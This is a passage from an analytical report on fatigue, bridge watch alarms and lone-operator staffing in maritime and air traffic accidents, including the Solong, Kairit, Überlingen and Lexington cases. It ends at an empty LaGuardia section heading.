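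The scores are also estimates for an average person. The specialists had no sleep records, so they used the software to estimate when such a person would sleep around the rota, and also tried shorter and longer sleep. The officer might have slept soundly for seven hours that evening or lain awake for most of it. Even with the same sleep, some people cope with a night watch much better than others.

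The model is probably weakest at handling people who change their sleeping hours, as the officer's rota made him do. The software predicted that an average officer's body clock would adjust during the two weeks on board. Cleator and colleagues found little published detail about how it calculates such adjustments, and warned that different methods could drastically change how much of a night shift falls below 70%. The Institutes for Behavior Resources, which sells SAFTE-FAST, has since released the original SAFTE functions as free software, separately from the commercial product.

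Chaiken (2005), in *A Verification and Analysis of the USAF/DOD Fatigue Model*, rebuilt the model to check an earlier program that used it. He found that, for someone sleeping four hours a night, adding a one-hour afternoon nap lowered the average predicted effectiveness, because the nap changed the program's estimate of the person's body clock. Later versions may have corrected this, but it is a reason to be cautious about the model's predictions for any rota that splits sleep into blocks at odd hours.

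### Checking the model against railway accidents

The main evidence linking these scores to accidents comes from railways. For *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (2008), Hursh, Raslear and colleagues collected the work histories of freight train crews for the 30 days before about 400 accidents that involved human error and 1,000 that involved faults in track or equipment. They used the model to estimate each crew member's score at the time of the accident and over those 30 days.

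If fatigue had no effect, the share of accidents at each score would match the share of working time spent at it. Crews spent 19% of their working time at scores of 70 or below, but 23% of the human-error accidents happened then, about 21% more than expected. Crew fatigue should not make broken rails more common, so the researchers expected no such pattern in accidents caused by track or equipment.

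| Score | Share of working time | Human-error accidents, compared with expected | Track and equipment accidents, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42% | −16% | −15% |
| 80 or below | 35% | +14% | +16% |
| 70 or below | 19% | +21% | +24% |
| 60 or below | 7% | +39% | +10% |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | +65% | −15% |

(The table leaves out people who regularly worked nights, whom the researchers analysed separately.)

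The model works as intended at the lowest scores, where human-error accidents rise steeply but track and equipment accidents do not. The researchers divided the scores into six bands and found a correlation of −0.93 between score and human-error risk, compared with −0.14 for track and equipment risk. The −0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it is based on six averages. It shows that risk rises steadily as scores fall, but not that the model can identify which shifts will end in an accident.

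The evidence is much weaker for scores near the Commodore Goodwill's. At scores between 60 and 70, human-error accidents were 10% more common than expected, while track and equipment accidents were 33% more common. Fatigue cannot easily explain the increase in track and equipment accidents, so something else about those working hours may have raised the risk of both kinds of accident.

Hursh was testing his own model, and the results are correlations. He and his colleagues warned against using scores based only on work schedules to judge a particular person's fatigue, but they thought a model could help in an accident investigation if the investigators also had information about that person's sleep and health. The Jersey investigators had to use the model without the sleep data.

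Later work gives mixed support. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Fatigue Status US Railroad Industry* (2013) used workers' sleep logs and found that every group of railway workers had less exposure to fatigue than the crews in human-error accidents. Tabak and Raslear (2010), in *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models*, applied the railway test to a different model and found that its results were related to those of the SAFTE software, although the two models could both be wrong. Sherry and Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations*, found that none of the models they compared predicted the effects of restricted sleep very well, and both of the ship's rotas were likely to restrict sleep.

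### Did fatigue contribute?

The model could only show that an average officer on this rota would probably have been tired. To decide whether tiredness contributed to the collision, the investigators compared the officer's behaviour with a list of symptoms in international guidelines on fatigue at sea. They pointed to his focus on the checklist, his misjudgement of the turn and the passing distance, and his failure to see how serious the situation had become, and judged that fatigue was likely a "significant contributing factor". The Bahamas Maritime Authority is more cautious in its conclusions, stating that fatigue probably reduced the officer's performance and "may have influenced" his judgement.

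The cautious version is better supported, because each symptom has another plausible explanation. The officer concentrated on the checklist because arrival was an hour away and the checks were due. He also took L'Ecume II for a vessel engaged in fishing, expected it to hold its course, and judged the distance by eye without checking how his turn had changed the predicted passing distance. Close passes seem to have been a habit on this bridge. Half an hour earlier, the ship had passed between two other vessels, about half a mile from each, with a collision warning on the radar. The master expected officers to call whenever they could not keep a mile clear, but they rarely did.

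The officer's behaviour also doesn't look like a lapse. He saw the trawler early, pointed it out, made several calls and changed course twice before the final turn. Slow reactions cannot explain much either, because he had 11 minutes after his first turn. If a rested person presses a button in a quarter of a second, taking 44% longer adds about a tenth of a second. Fatigue could still have made it harder for him to break off from the checklist or question his first impression, but the model does not predict this. As Chaiken explains, it estimates a general mental resource, and the effect on a particular job depends on how much that job needs it.

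Another difficulty is that the rota would have produced similar scores on other early mornings when the ship reached Jersey safely. Fatigue could have raised the risk on all of those mornings and led to an accident on only one, but so could the muted alarm, the close passes and the lookout's other jobs. One way to separate these factors would be to compare how the same officer passed small vessels on afternoons when he was well rested. If he left equally small gaps and made equally few checks, habit would be the better explanation. The investigators report no such comparison.

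Fatigue probably made the collision more likely, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The effect of the lookout's absence is easier to assess. He had read a passing distance of zero from the radar several minutes before the collision, and if he had interrupted the telephone call, the officer would have had time to make a large turn.

### How often investigators find fatigue

*Fatigue in transportation* (Marcus and Rosekind, 2017) reviewed 182 major investigations that the US National Transportation Safety Board completed between 2001 and 2012. The board identified fatigue as a probable cause, a contributing factor or a finding in 20% of them. The share ranged from 40% of road investigations to 4% of marine ones.

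The board chooses which accidents to investigate in depth, and a finding of fatigue does not necessarily mean that fatigue caused the accident. Its findings therefore do not show that sailors are ten times less likely than drivers to have accidents because of fatigue. Other methods give different results. A US Coast Guard analysis of 279 incidents in 1996 found that fatigue contributed to 16% of critical vessel casualties.

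Results also depend on how thoroughly investigators look. In 1998 the US Federal Highway Administration estimated that fatigue was involved in 0.53% to 1.3% of all large truck crashes reported by police, and in 12% to 29% of those that killed only people in the truck. The National Transportation Safety Board used 72-hour histories to examine 182 crashes that killed the truck driver, and found fatigue in 31%. Fatal crashes probably involve fatigue more often than minor ones, but the highway agency also concluded that more thorough investigations find more of it. The true share of accidents that involve fatigue is unknown, and the safety board thinks the usual counts are too low.

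### Scores before the shift

Fatigue models are better suited to planning shifts than to explaining accidents. They predict how a rota affects people on average, which is what a company needs to know when choosing between rotas, and a mistaken warning may lead to nothing more than an extra break. The Federal Railroad Administration has a procedure in which US railways run planned schedules through an approved model and report those that risk exceeding a fatigue threshold. After the Jersey collision, the investigators recommended something similar for ships whose owners want to run them with fewer than three watches.

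A warning before the shift helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 July 2026, a Qantas turboprop landing at Sydney Airport narrowly missed a Qantas Boeing 737 that had clearance to cross the runway. *Five of the 10 air traffic controllers on duty*, a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, describes an internal log of the controllers' fatigue ratings that Reuters obtained. Of the ten controllers on duty, five were rated high, one medium and one low, and three had no rating. A shift manager said in a recorded call that two of the three controllers directly involved were rated high and the third medium.

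These ratings do not show that fatigue caused the near-miss. Like the ship's scores, they are estimates based on factors such as schedules and workload, and do not measure whether a controller is tired. Half of the ten controllers were rated high, so a random group of three would include at least two with high ratings half the time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is still investigating.

The ratings do show that the employer had a warning. Managers can respond to a high rating by giving a controller longer breaks, limiting the traffic they handle or ending their shift early. Two Australian controllers told Reuters that colleagues routinely work despite high ratings. They said heavy traffic and the recurring staff shortages in control towers make these measures hard to apply. One had never seen a controller taken off duty for being too tired.

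## The Solong collision, 2025: a lone watchkeeper with the watch alarm off

A fatigue rating gives a warning before a shift, while a ship's watch alarm checks every few minutes during the shift that somebody on the bridge is awake. On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea, killing one of the Solong's crew. The master was alone on the bridge and the watch alarm was off.

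### The watch

Solong had left Grangemouth in Scotland the previous evening, bound for Rotterdam. The master, Vladimir Motin, went off watch shortly before 23:00, according to IIMS's *MAIB publishes interim report on North Sea collision*. He returned at 07:00 as the only watchkeeper. (These are UK times. The ship's clocks were an hour ahead.)

The tanker, Stena Immaculate, lay at anchor off the Humber Estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The Independent's *Ship captain jailed over fatal crash off Yorkshire coast* reports that it was visible on Solong's radar for 36 minutes before the collision. Solong was travelling at about 16 knots, so it was nearly 10 nautical miles away when the tanker became visible. Solong stayed on autopilot and never changed course or speed. At 09:47 it struck the tanker's side, and the explosion and fire killed Mark Angelo Pernia, a seaman at Solong's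 bow.

Accounts differ on how long Motin could have seen the tanker by eye. In the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026), prosecutors put it at 12 minutes and describe the visibility as clear. But the interim report by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, quoted in the BBC's *Ships had no lookouts before crash, says report*, describes patchy visibility of between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. At its speed, Solong would cover 2 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes and 0.25 nautical miles in less than a minute. Radar works in fog, so in either case he could have seen the tanker on the screen much earlier.

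### Two explanations

Motin told the court he was awake and on the bridge throughout. He said he identified the risk of collision at 8 miles, watched the tanker by eye from about 3 miles, and decided to turn at about 1 mile, when he had roughly four minutes left. He then pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on, thinking he had switched to manual steering. *Captain of Boxship Solong Convicted of Manslaughter for Deadly Allision* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that he blamed new stickers on the controls for the mistake. When the ship did not turn, he suspected a steering fault like one he had heard about on a sister ship, and tried to reset the steering.

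The trial judge did not believe that Motin had mistakenly thought he had control while the autopilot was still steering, though people do sometimes make this kind of mistake. Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, noted that the top button was for the autopilot and the bottom one for manual steering. Another captain had explained the stickers to Motin in April 2024, and Motin had since sailed with them for months without difficulty. With half a mile to go, he could still have ordered a crash stop, an emergency use of the engine to halt the ship, which would also have turned it about 20 degrees. For a full minute after the impact he only pulled back the throttle, and he told none of his crew about a steering problem.

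The judge thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout since about 09:00 and saw the tanker only on impact or just before. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that time, but neither was there as a lookout. The judge did not say in the ruling whether they distracted him.

A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026, and three days later the judge, Baker, sentenced him to six years in prison. The verdict did not settle which explanation was true. Baker based the sentence on the failure to look because he considered Motin's own version worse, since it meant that Motin had seen the tanker and sailed into it without warning anyone. The Independent reports that Baker found a "blatant disregard" for the risk of death, but in his published remarks he concluded that the case fell just short of that.

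Nobody has established that fatigue contributed. Motin denied falling asleep, and the judge's ruling and sentencing remarks do not mention sleep or tiredness. He had about eight hours off before the watch, and the collision happened in mid-morning, when the body clock does not favour sleep. Both facts make sleep-related fatigue less likely than in a collision at 05:35, but they don't rule it out, because he may have slept for only part of his time off. Marine Industry News' *North Sea collision* lists fatigue management among the subjects the Marine Accident Investigation Branch is examining. The branch announced its initial findings in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025) and does not appear to have published its final report by early December 2026.

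### When one person may keep the lookout

International collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and any other means available. A separate international watchkeeping code allows the officer in charge to be the only lookout in daylight. The officer must first be sure this is safe, given the visibility, the traffic and any dangers nearby, and must be able to call someone to the bridge immediately. At night there should be a second person.

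Motin argued that he did not need a separate lookout because visibility was good. That argument fails if visibility was patchy, as the interim report says. If it was clear, as prosecutors say, he may have had better grounds for being alone, but his failure to see a 183-metre tanker is harder to excuse.

Stena Immaculate had no dedicated lookout either. Its operator, Crowley, responded that a ship at anchor has different watch requirements from one under way (The Maritime Executive, *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*). A lookout on the tanker might have sounded a warning, but a ship at anchor can't quickly move aside.

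### How a watch alarm works

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set the technical standard in its *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). The alarm stays silent for a set interval of between 3 and 12 minutes, then flashes a light to prompt the officer to reset it, usually by pressing a button. If nobody does, it alerts more and more people.

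| If nobody resets the alarm | With a 3-minute interval | With a 12-minute interval |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who could help | 5 min | 14 min |

On larger ships the last stage can sound up to a minute and a half later, to give the master or back-up officer time to reach the bridge. The remote alarms must be loud enough to wake someone. The reset buttons must be where there is a proper view out, so an officer cannot reset the alarm from a cabin. Holding a button down does not delay the next warning. Only the master should be able to change the interval or switch the alarm off.

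The Maritime Executive reported from the trial that Solong's system required someone to press a button every 30 minutes. At 16 knots, a ship travels 8 nautical miles in that time. The longest interval the standard allows is 12 minutes, so either the reported figure is wrong or the equipment did not comply. The judge's published documents do not include the interval.

Motin routinely sailed with the alarm off. Baker called this "knowingly flouting SOLAS", the main international convention on safety at sea, but did not find that an active alarm would have prevented the collision. If Motin was asleep, the alarm could have woken him or brought someone else to the bridge. If he was awake and doing something else, he would have needed to press a button only about three times in the 36 minutes that the tanker was on the radar, and could have done so without looking at the screen.

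### Two officers who did fall asleep

An alarm would probably have helped more on the Kairit, a cargo ship that nearly ran aground in Denmark on 13 October 2024. The Maltese marine safety report *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (MSIU, 2025) describes a chief officer who took the watch at midnight and was due to keep it until 07:00. He had been awake from about 07:00 to 22:00 the previous day while the ship loaded and prepared to sail, and then had at most two hours' rest.

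At about 05:40 he sent the lookout to do a safety round and check for water in the bottom of the cargo holds, and soon afterwards fell asleep in the bridge chair. The ship missed a turn and headed for the Danish coast. Swedish and Danish shore services tried to reach the ship, but he slept through radio calls, alarms and a ringing telephone. The master arrived at 06:50 to take the next watch and turned the ship away.

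MSIU estimated that the officer had been asleep for about an hour, probably deeply. The telephone had not woken him, and an alarm on the bridge might not have either. But even at the longest permitted interval, an alarm would have sounded in the master's cabin within 12.5 minutes of the last reset, leaving most of that hour to correct the course. Neither man could remember whether the alarm had been on at midnight.

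The investigators said they lacked the information to analyse fatigue, partly because they could not check how well the officer had slept. He also reported feeling fresh the next day. Their caution makes sense on whether he was short of sleep over weeks, but the case for fatigue that morning is strong, since he had rested for no more than two hours in almost 23 and then fell asleep on duty. MSIU did count his work schedule in port as a contributing factor.

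On 22 May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten ran aground near Trondheim, Norway, a few metres from a house. The second officer said he fell asleep while alone on watch, according to a statement by the Norwegian police (Politiet, 2025). The ship hit land at 05:06, five hours after the captain went off duty, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026). The police also looked into the crew's working and rest hours. The officer's admission alone doesn't show whether he fell asleep mainly because of short sleep, monotony or the time of day.

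The captain had not switched on the alarm when the ship left port. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, he took its key with him at midnight, so nobody else could activate it. Norway's maritime authority thought a working alarm might have prevented the accident, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The captain's lawyer argued that the ship was going so fast that it could have run aground anyway.

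The lawyer's argument depends on the alarm interval. At 16 knots, the ship would have covered about 3.3 nautical miles before a 12-minute alarm sounded on the bridge, but only about 0.9 with a 3-minute one. In a fjord, the longer interval could easily be too long. Judging the argument also requires knowing when the officer fell asleep.

### Why the alarm is so often off

The captain of NCL Salten forgot to turn on the watch alarm. He told the court that he had been preoccupied with a problem with the ship's cargo and draught (how deep it sits in the water), and was still dealing with it when he handed over the watch. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the court considered this a clear and blameworthy failure by an experienced captain and gave him a 30-day suspended sentence. The officer who took over could not turn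 the alarm on because its controls were locked to stop tired officers from turning it off.

The standard includes an automatic mode in which the alarm starts whenever the autopilot does, which would make this kind of forgetting less likely. But the master can also choose a mode that keeps the alarm off.

Some captains deliberately leave the watch alarm off, as Motin did, though prosecutors never learned his reason. An obvious motive is annoyance. During a seven-hour watch like the one on Kairit, an officer would have to respond to a 12-minute alarm about 35 times, or a 3-minute one about 140 times. Nearly every alarm would interrupt someone who was already awake. The Commodore Goodwill's muted radar alarm had a similar problem. A longer interval is less annoying but gives the ship more time to hit something while the officer sleeps.

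Pressing the button shows only that someone is there and awake enough to press it, although IMO describes the system as monitoring the officer's awareness. The officer might be reading a message or doing paperwork, and pressing the button can become a habit. The Commodore Goodwill's officer was busy with his arrival checks and would still have pressed it every time. Cameras that track a driver's gaze come closer to measuring attention, although people can look at something without taking it in.

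### Negligence and poor monitoring

The Marine Accident Investigation Branch considers people poor monitors, as Mackworth's experiments and Bainbridge's argument also suggest. Its 2004 *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* examined 66 accidents and found that a third of the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night. It recommended that merchant ships above 500 gross tons carry a master and at least two other watchkeeping officers. Twenty years later Kairit, at almost 3,000 gross tons, had a master and one other watchkeeping officer. After a vessel ran aground and was lost in Scotland in June 2025, the branch repeated the warning to fishing crews in *Is your watch alarm operational?*

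The kind of monitoring lapse studied in laboratories does not explain the Solong collision well. Mackworth's observers missed a momentary jump, but the tanker stayed on the radar for 36 minutes, and even an occasional glance should have found it. If the judge is right, Motin had stopped looking altogether. The autopilot worked correctly, holding its set course, and avoiding other ships was the master's job.

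The judge blamed "complacency and arrogance" for the missing alarm. When MSIU investigated a missing lookout and a disabled alarm on Kairit, it emphasised pressure on the crew instead. Kairit had eight people and eight cabins, which left no room for another officer, and the lookout's safety round was routine work that somebody had to do. Pressure on the crew explains the absent lookout well but the disabled alarm less well, since the alarm needed no extra crew or cabin.

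The court also has a different task from the safety investigators, who look for ways to prevent a repeat. It has to decide whether one person fell far below the standard expected of him. People are bad at monitoring, which is a reason to be lenient about a lapse of attention. But it makes switching off the alarm harder to excuse, because the alarm is there to catch such lapses.

Prosecution may persuade some captains to stop deliberately sailing with the alarm off. It is less likely to help a captain who forgets to turn it on, or an officer who has had two hours' rest. After the Kairit incident, the company added a third watchkeeping officer and required audits and inspections across its fleet to include checks of the watch alarm.

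## Air traffic controllers covering several positions: Überlingen, Lexington and LaGuardia

An air traffic controller working at night may have several jobs, whereas the master of Solong had only one and little to do for most of the watch. By day, control centres and towers divide the work into positions. In a tower, for example, one controller handles landings and take-offs while another directs vehicles and taxiing aircraft. When traffic thins out, one person takes over two or more positions, an arrangement called combined positions. This is efficient as long as the jobs don't need attention at the same time, because nobody can watch two places or listen to two people at once.

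An automatic alert is supposed to catch conflicts that a controller overlooks. In fatal accidents at Überlingen in 2002 and LaGuardia in 2026, the alert was missing or silent. At Lexington in 2006, the controller was working alone on about two hours of sleep.

### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner collided almost 35,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace under an agreement with Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the night almost second by second. (Times here are local, two hours ahead of those in the German report.)

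Two controllers came on duty at 19:50. At about 23:00 the supervisor and the manager of the technical systems finished work, and the controllers took over parts of both jobs. About 15 minutes later one of the two went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance, and did not expect to return until traffic picked up in the morning. Zurich had once rostered three controllers at night so that two could work while the third took a break. Staff shortages reduced the roster to two, but the long breaks continued, which left one person working. The practice was unofficial, but managers had known about it for years.

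The remaining controller covered all of Zurich's airspace. He did the work of both a radar controller, who gives aircraft instructions, and a planning controller, who looks ahead for conflicts between their routes.

Meanwhile, technicians had started about six hours of work to reorganise the airspace. At 23:13 they switched the controller's radar to a backup mode. It still showed the aircraft, but it no longer matched them automatically with their flight plans or displayed the visual alert for converging aircraft. He did not realise the alert was missing. Nothing on his screen indicated this, and the written instructions, which he had not read, did not explain it. At 23:23, with his agreement, the technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. That left a backup telephone system, which developed a fault.

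Then a delayed Airbus A320 needed guidance into the nearby regional airport at Friedrichshafen. Neither controller had known it was coming when one of them left to rest. The approach used a different radio frequency, so the remaining controller set up a second workstation and rolled his chair between the two, whose screens showed maps at different scales. With two radios he could not use a headset, and crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time. He also had to telephone the Friedrichshafen tower about the Airbus, but he tried seven times on the backup system and never got through.

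| Local time | In the air | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 23:30:11 | The Tupolev calls Zurich at 36,000 feet, a height the Boeing reached 21 seconds earlier. They are 64 nautical miles apart | The controller does not notice the conflict |
| About 23:33:00 | | The visual alert would have appeared |
| 23:33:36 | | Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, whose own alert has gone off, begin 11 attempts to telephone Zurich |
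| 23:33:49 | | Last moment for a routine instruction to restore safe separation |
| 23:34:49 | | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 23:34:56 | The on-board systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | |
| 23:35:00 | | An audible alert sounds once, and nobody hears it |
| 23:35:03 | The Tupolev keeps descending | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 23:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending | The controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear them |
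| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide | |

### The controller and the on-board system disagree

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger continues, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, and one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

TCAS issued its instructions just as the controller finished giving his. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew were already descending on the controller's instruction and continued, although a pilot with no assigned duties on that flight twice pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS instructions, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions.

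Either set of instructions would probably have worked without the other. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU concludes that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued its own.

He could not see the disagreement directly, because TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground. He depended on the Boeing's crew to tell him, but when they did, 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. His radar updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was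 ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. That rule tells crews which instruction to follow, but a controller may still not know that TCAS has told an aircraft to climb or descend. The BFU therefore also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

### Workload or missing equipment

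The BFU thinks one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely. It adds that on an ordinary night he was more likely to lose track of the traffic from having too little to do than too much. The work was hard because he had to run two workstations and spent time on the telephone. Some of his workload therefore came from equipment that had stopped working, and some of the missing equipment would have helped him however busy he was.

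| What the controller lacked | Work this added | Warning this removed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels on the radar | Matching aircraft with flight plans by hand | None |
| Working telephones | Seven failed calls about the Airbus | The calls from Karlsruhe |
| The visual alert | None | About two and a half minutes' notice of the collision |
| A second controller | A second workstation and frequency | A colleague looking for conflicts he had missed |

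The visual alert is the easiest to assess, because its loss did not add to the controller's workload. If it had been available, it would have appeared on both screens almost two minutes before he acted. BFU is confident that he could then have separated the aircraft with one instruction, so the alert would almost certainly have prevented the accident.

The effect of the telephone outage is less certain. Karlsruhe first tried to call 73 seconds before the controller gave his instruction, but only 13 seconds before the last moment when a routine instruction would have been in time. If that call had got through at once, he would have had very little time to give a routine instruction, although probably enough for a more urgent one. The direct lines came back at 23:34:37, but nobody told him, and four calls on them went unanswered.

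BFU lists as causes the late instruction, the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory, inconsistent rules about TCAS, and managers who did not keep all the open workstations staffed and tolerated one controller working while the other rested. It does not list the missing alert or the telephones. It reasons that the alert is only a safety net and that controllers must be able to separate aircraft without one. That is a reasonable standard for the job, but this controller did not know the alert was unavailable. The company had planned the technical work in advance but had not assessed the risk of doing it with only one controller working.

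Fatigue is not on the list either. The controller had been off duty for 22 hours before the shift and had been at work for less than four hours. His hours, unlike the rota on the Commodore Goodwill, give little reason to suspect that he was short of sleep, though they don't show how he had slept.

### A second controller in Zurich

The planning controller's job was to compare the radar picture with printed strips listing each aircraft's route and height. The strips alone did not reveal the conflict, because both aircraft were flying direct routes that no longer matched the strips. But the radar showed them converging at the same height for more than five minutes. A colleague doing the planning job would have had the conflict on the radar screen and a duty to look for it. The case for a second person is therefore stronger here than in the experiments on social loafing, where two people shared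 the same check.

A colleague could have handled the Airbus instead. Zurich's manual required controllers to give their full attention to any approach they were guiding, so by the company's own rules the Zurich controller already had more than one person's work. The BFU recommended keeping at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with another for approaches to Friedrichshafen and enough extra staff to cover breaks.

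The man resting in the lounge was no substitute for a colleague in the control room. The controller would have had to telephone him, overcome any reluctance to disturb him and wait for him to arrive. He would also have needed a reason to call, and if he had noticed the conflict in time to send for help, he could have solved it himself.

The controller shared the room with several technicians, a systems manager, an expert assigned to link the technicians with the controllers, and an assistant who helped with routine tasks. None of them was watching the traffic, so he had no one to catch his mistakes. He did not know why the systems manager and the expert were there, and he took the expert for another technician. Assistants were not trained to monitor traffic, and they avoided commenting on how controllers worked because some controllers thought it was not their place.

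Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had written rules for working with one controller during the day. A supervisor had to check the traffic often, and a controller from a neighbouring sector could step in. Neither protection existed at night. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone, and the investigation of that incident found that the lack of a second controller had made the situation worse. After the Überlingen report, Skyguide accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

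### Lexington, 2006

The lone controller at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky, had working equipment and much less traffic, but he was short of sleep. Just after 06:06 on 27 August 2006, Comair flight 5191 tried to take off from runway 26 instead of the longer runway 22 and ran off the end. Forty-nine of the 50 people on board died, according to *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The first officer survived with serious injuries.

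The controller had worked from 06:30 to 14:30 the previous day and returned at 23:30 for an eight-hour night shift. CBS News reports that the nine-hour break between shifts met the federal minimum of eight hours. He told investigators that he had slept for about two hours during the break.

The Lexington controller was covering both the tower, which handles aircraft on and near the runways, and the radar, which handles aircraft further out. According to the board's findings, reproduced in the FAA's *LEX Findings* (2022), he missed two chances to notice the crew's error. When the airliner stopped short of the wrong runway, he was paying more attention to the radar and did not expect the crew to have trouble finding the right one. When it took off, he was doing an administrative task that could have waited.

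Workload is a weak explanation for the second lapse, because the controller's radar work had just eased when the mistake was easiest to see, although it was still dark. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, he handed his other aircraft over to the regional centre at about 06:05:40. Comair 5191 began turning onto the wrong runway about one second later and crashed less than a minute after that.

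### How the board weighed his fatigue

The board found that the controller was most likely fatigued, but it could not determine how far this affected his decision not to watch the take-off, partly because he did not consistently watch take-offs anyway. The Commodore Goodwill investigation lacked this kind of comparison with normal behaviour.

Fatigue could still have mattered. A tired person may be less likely to think of an optional check, or to notice something odd at the edge of their vision, even if they sometimes skip the check when rested.

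The pilots had adequate signs and equipment to find the right runway but did not check which one they were on. In a letter on the accident, the NTSB names two contributing factors: the pilots' irrelevant conversation while taxiing and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. The board's statement of the cause does not mention the controller's fatigue or the staffing.

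Yet while the investigation was still under way, the board had already urged the FAA to reduce controller fatigue through longer rest periods and changes to shift rotation, as AVweb's *NTSB Links Controller Fatigue To Comair Crash At LEX* reports. The case for these changes did not depend on Lexington. Sleep Education, summarising the board's letter, reports four serious errors by tired controllers since 2001 and an average of only 2.3 hours' sleep before a midnight shift, close to the Lexington controller's two hours.

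### One controller where the FAA wanted two

FAA managers had said verbally that facilities like Lexington should have two controllers at night, one for the tower and one for radar. An official review published by the FAA (2022) found that local managers misunderstood the guidance and applied it inconsistently. On the day of the accident, 3 of the 62 facilities it covered had scheduled only one controller for the midnight shift.

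At Lexington the manager knew about the requirement but did not have the staff to meet it. A staffing study estimated that covering the nights with overtime would cost $135,000, according to Claims Journal's *Study* (2007), and the overtime budget was $17,000. FlightGlobal describes a November 2005 memo, apparently by the same manager, that proposed a cheaper plan in which the regional centre in Indianapolis would take over the radar between midnight and 06:30. The FAA did not implement it, partly because it would have had to reclassify the airspace.

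The board could not determine whether the single staffing contributed to the accident. Board member Deborah Hersman pressed the subject at the public meeting on the crash. Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007) reports that a witness confirmed to her that Lexington hired four controllers in the six months after the accident and two more later. Hersman argued that the manager could not get the staff he needed until people had died. This is a strong criticism of the FAA, but it doesn't show that another controller would have prevented the crash. According to AVweb's *NATCA*, the FAA thought a second controller might have made no difference.

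The FAA's doubt has some basis. If two controllers had divided the work as the guidance intended, the radar controller would have been looking at a screen rather than watching for an airliner lining up on the wrong runway. The tower controller, freed from radar duties, might have noticed the aircraft stopping in the wrong place. At take-off, however, he was occupied with paperwork, and a controller responsible only for the tower could have turned to the same paperwork. The Indianapolis plan would have been in force at 06:06 and would have had much the same effect, with one person still alone in the tower.

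The board proposed more direct remedies. Controllers would put off administrative tasks while aircraft are in their area, and would withhold take-off clearance until they had confirmed that the aircraft had crossed every runway on the way to its own. Comair 5191 had to cross runway 26 to reach runway 22, so the second rule would have required the controller to establish where it was before clearing it for take-off. A second controller helps only if that person is watching the runway, and this rule gives even a lone controller a reason to look there.

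### Later American rules on rest and night shifts

The shift pattern that left the Lexington controller with two hours' sleep was still common in 2014, when an expert committee examined it. Controllers finished a morning shift and returned at about 23:00 the same day. Wings reports that the committee was "astonished" that the rules still allowed this, and thought controllers were unlikely to get much sleep, if any, before the night shift.

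Another group of fatigue experts made similar recommendations in 2024, according to the National Academies. That April, the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, announced that controllers would need at least 10 hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. Under the 12-hour rule, a controller who finished at 14:30, as the one at Lexington did, could not start again until 02:30, so that rotation is now impractical. The rule doesn't ensure that controllers sleep during the day.

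The FAA also restricted lone night work. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026) reports that the overnight minimum has been two controllers since 2018, after several fell asleep while working alone. A second controller helps more against sleep than against overload, since each may have a full job. A break can also leave one of the two working alone, as happened in Zurich. Like the fatigue ratings in Sydney, rest rules help only where a tower has enough people to follow them.

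### LaGuardia, 2026

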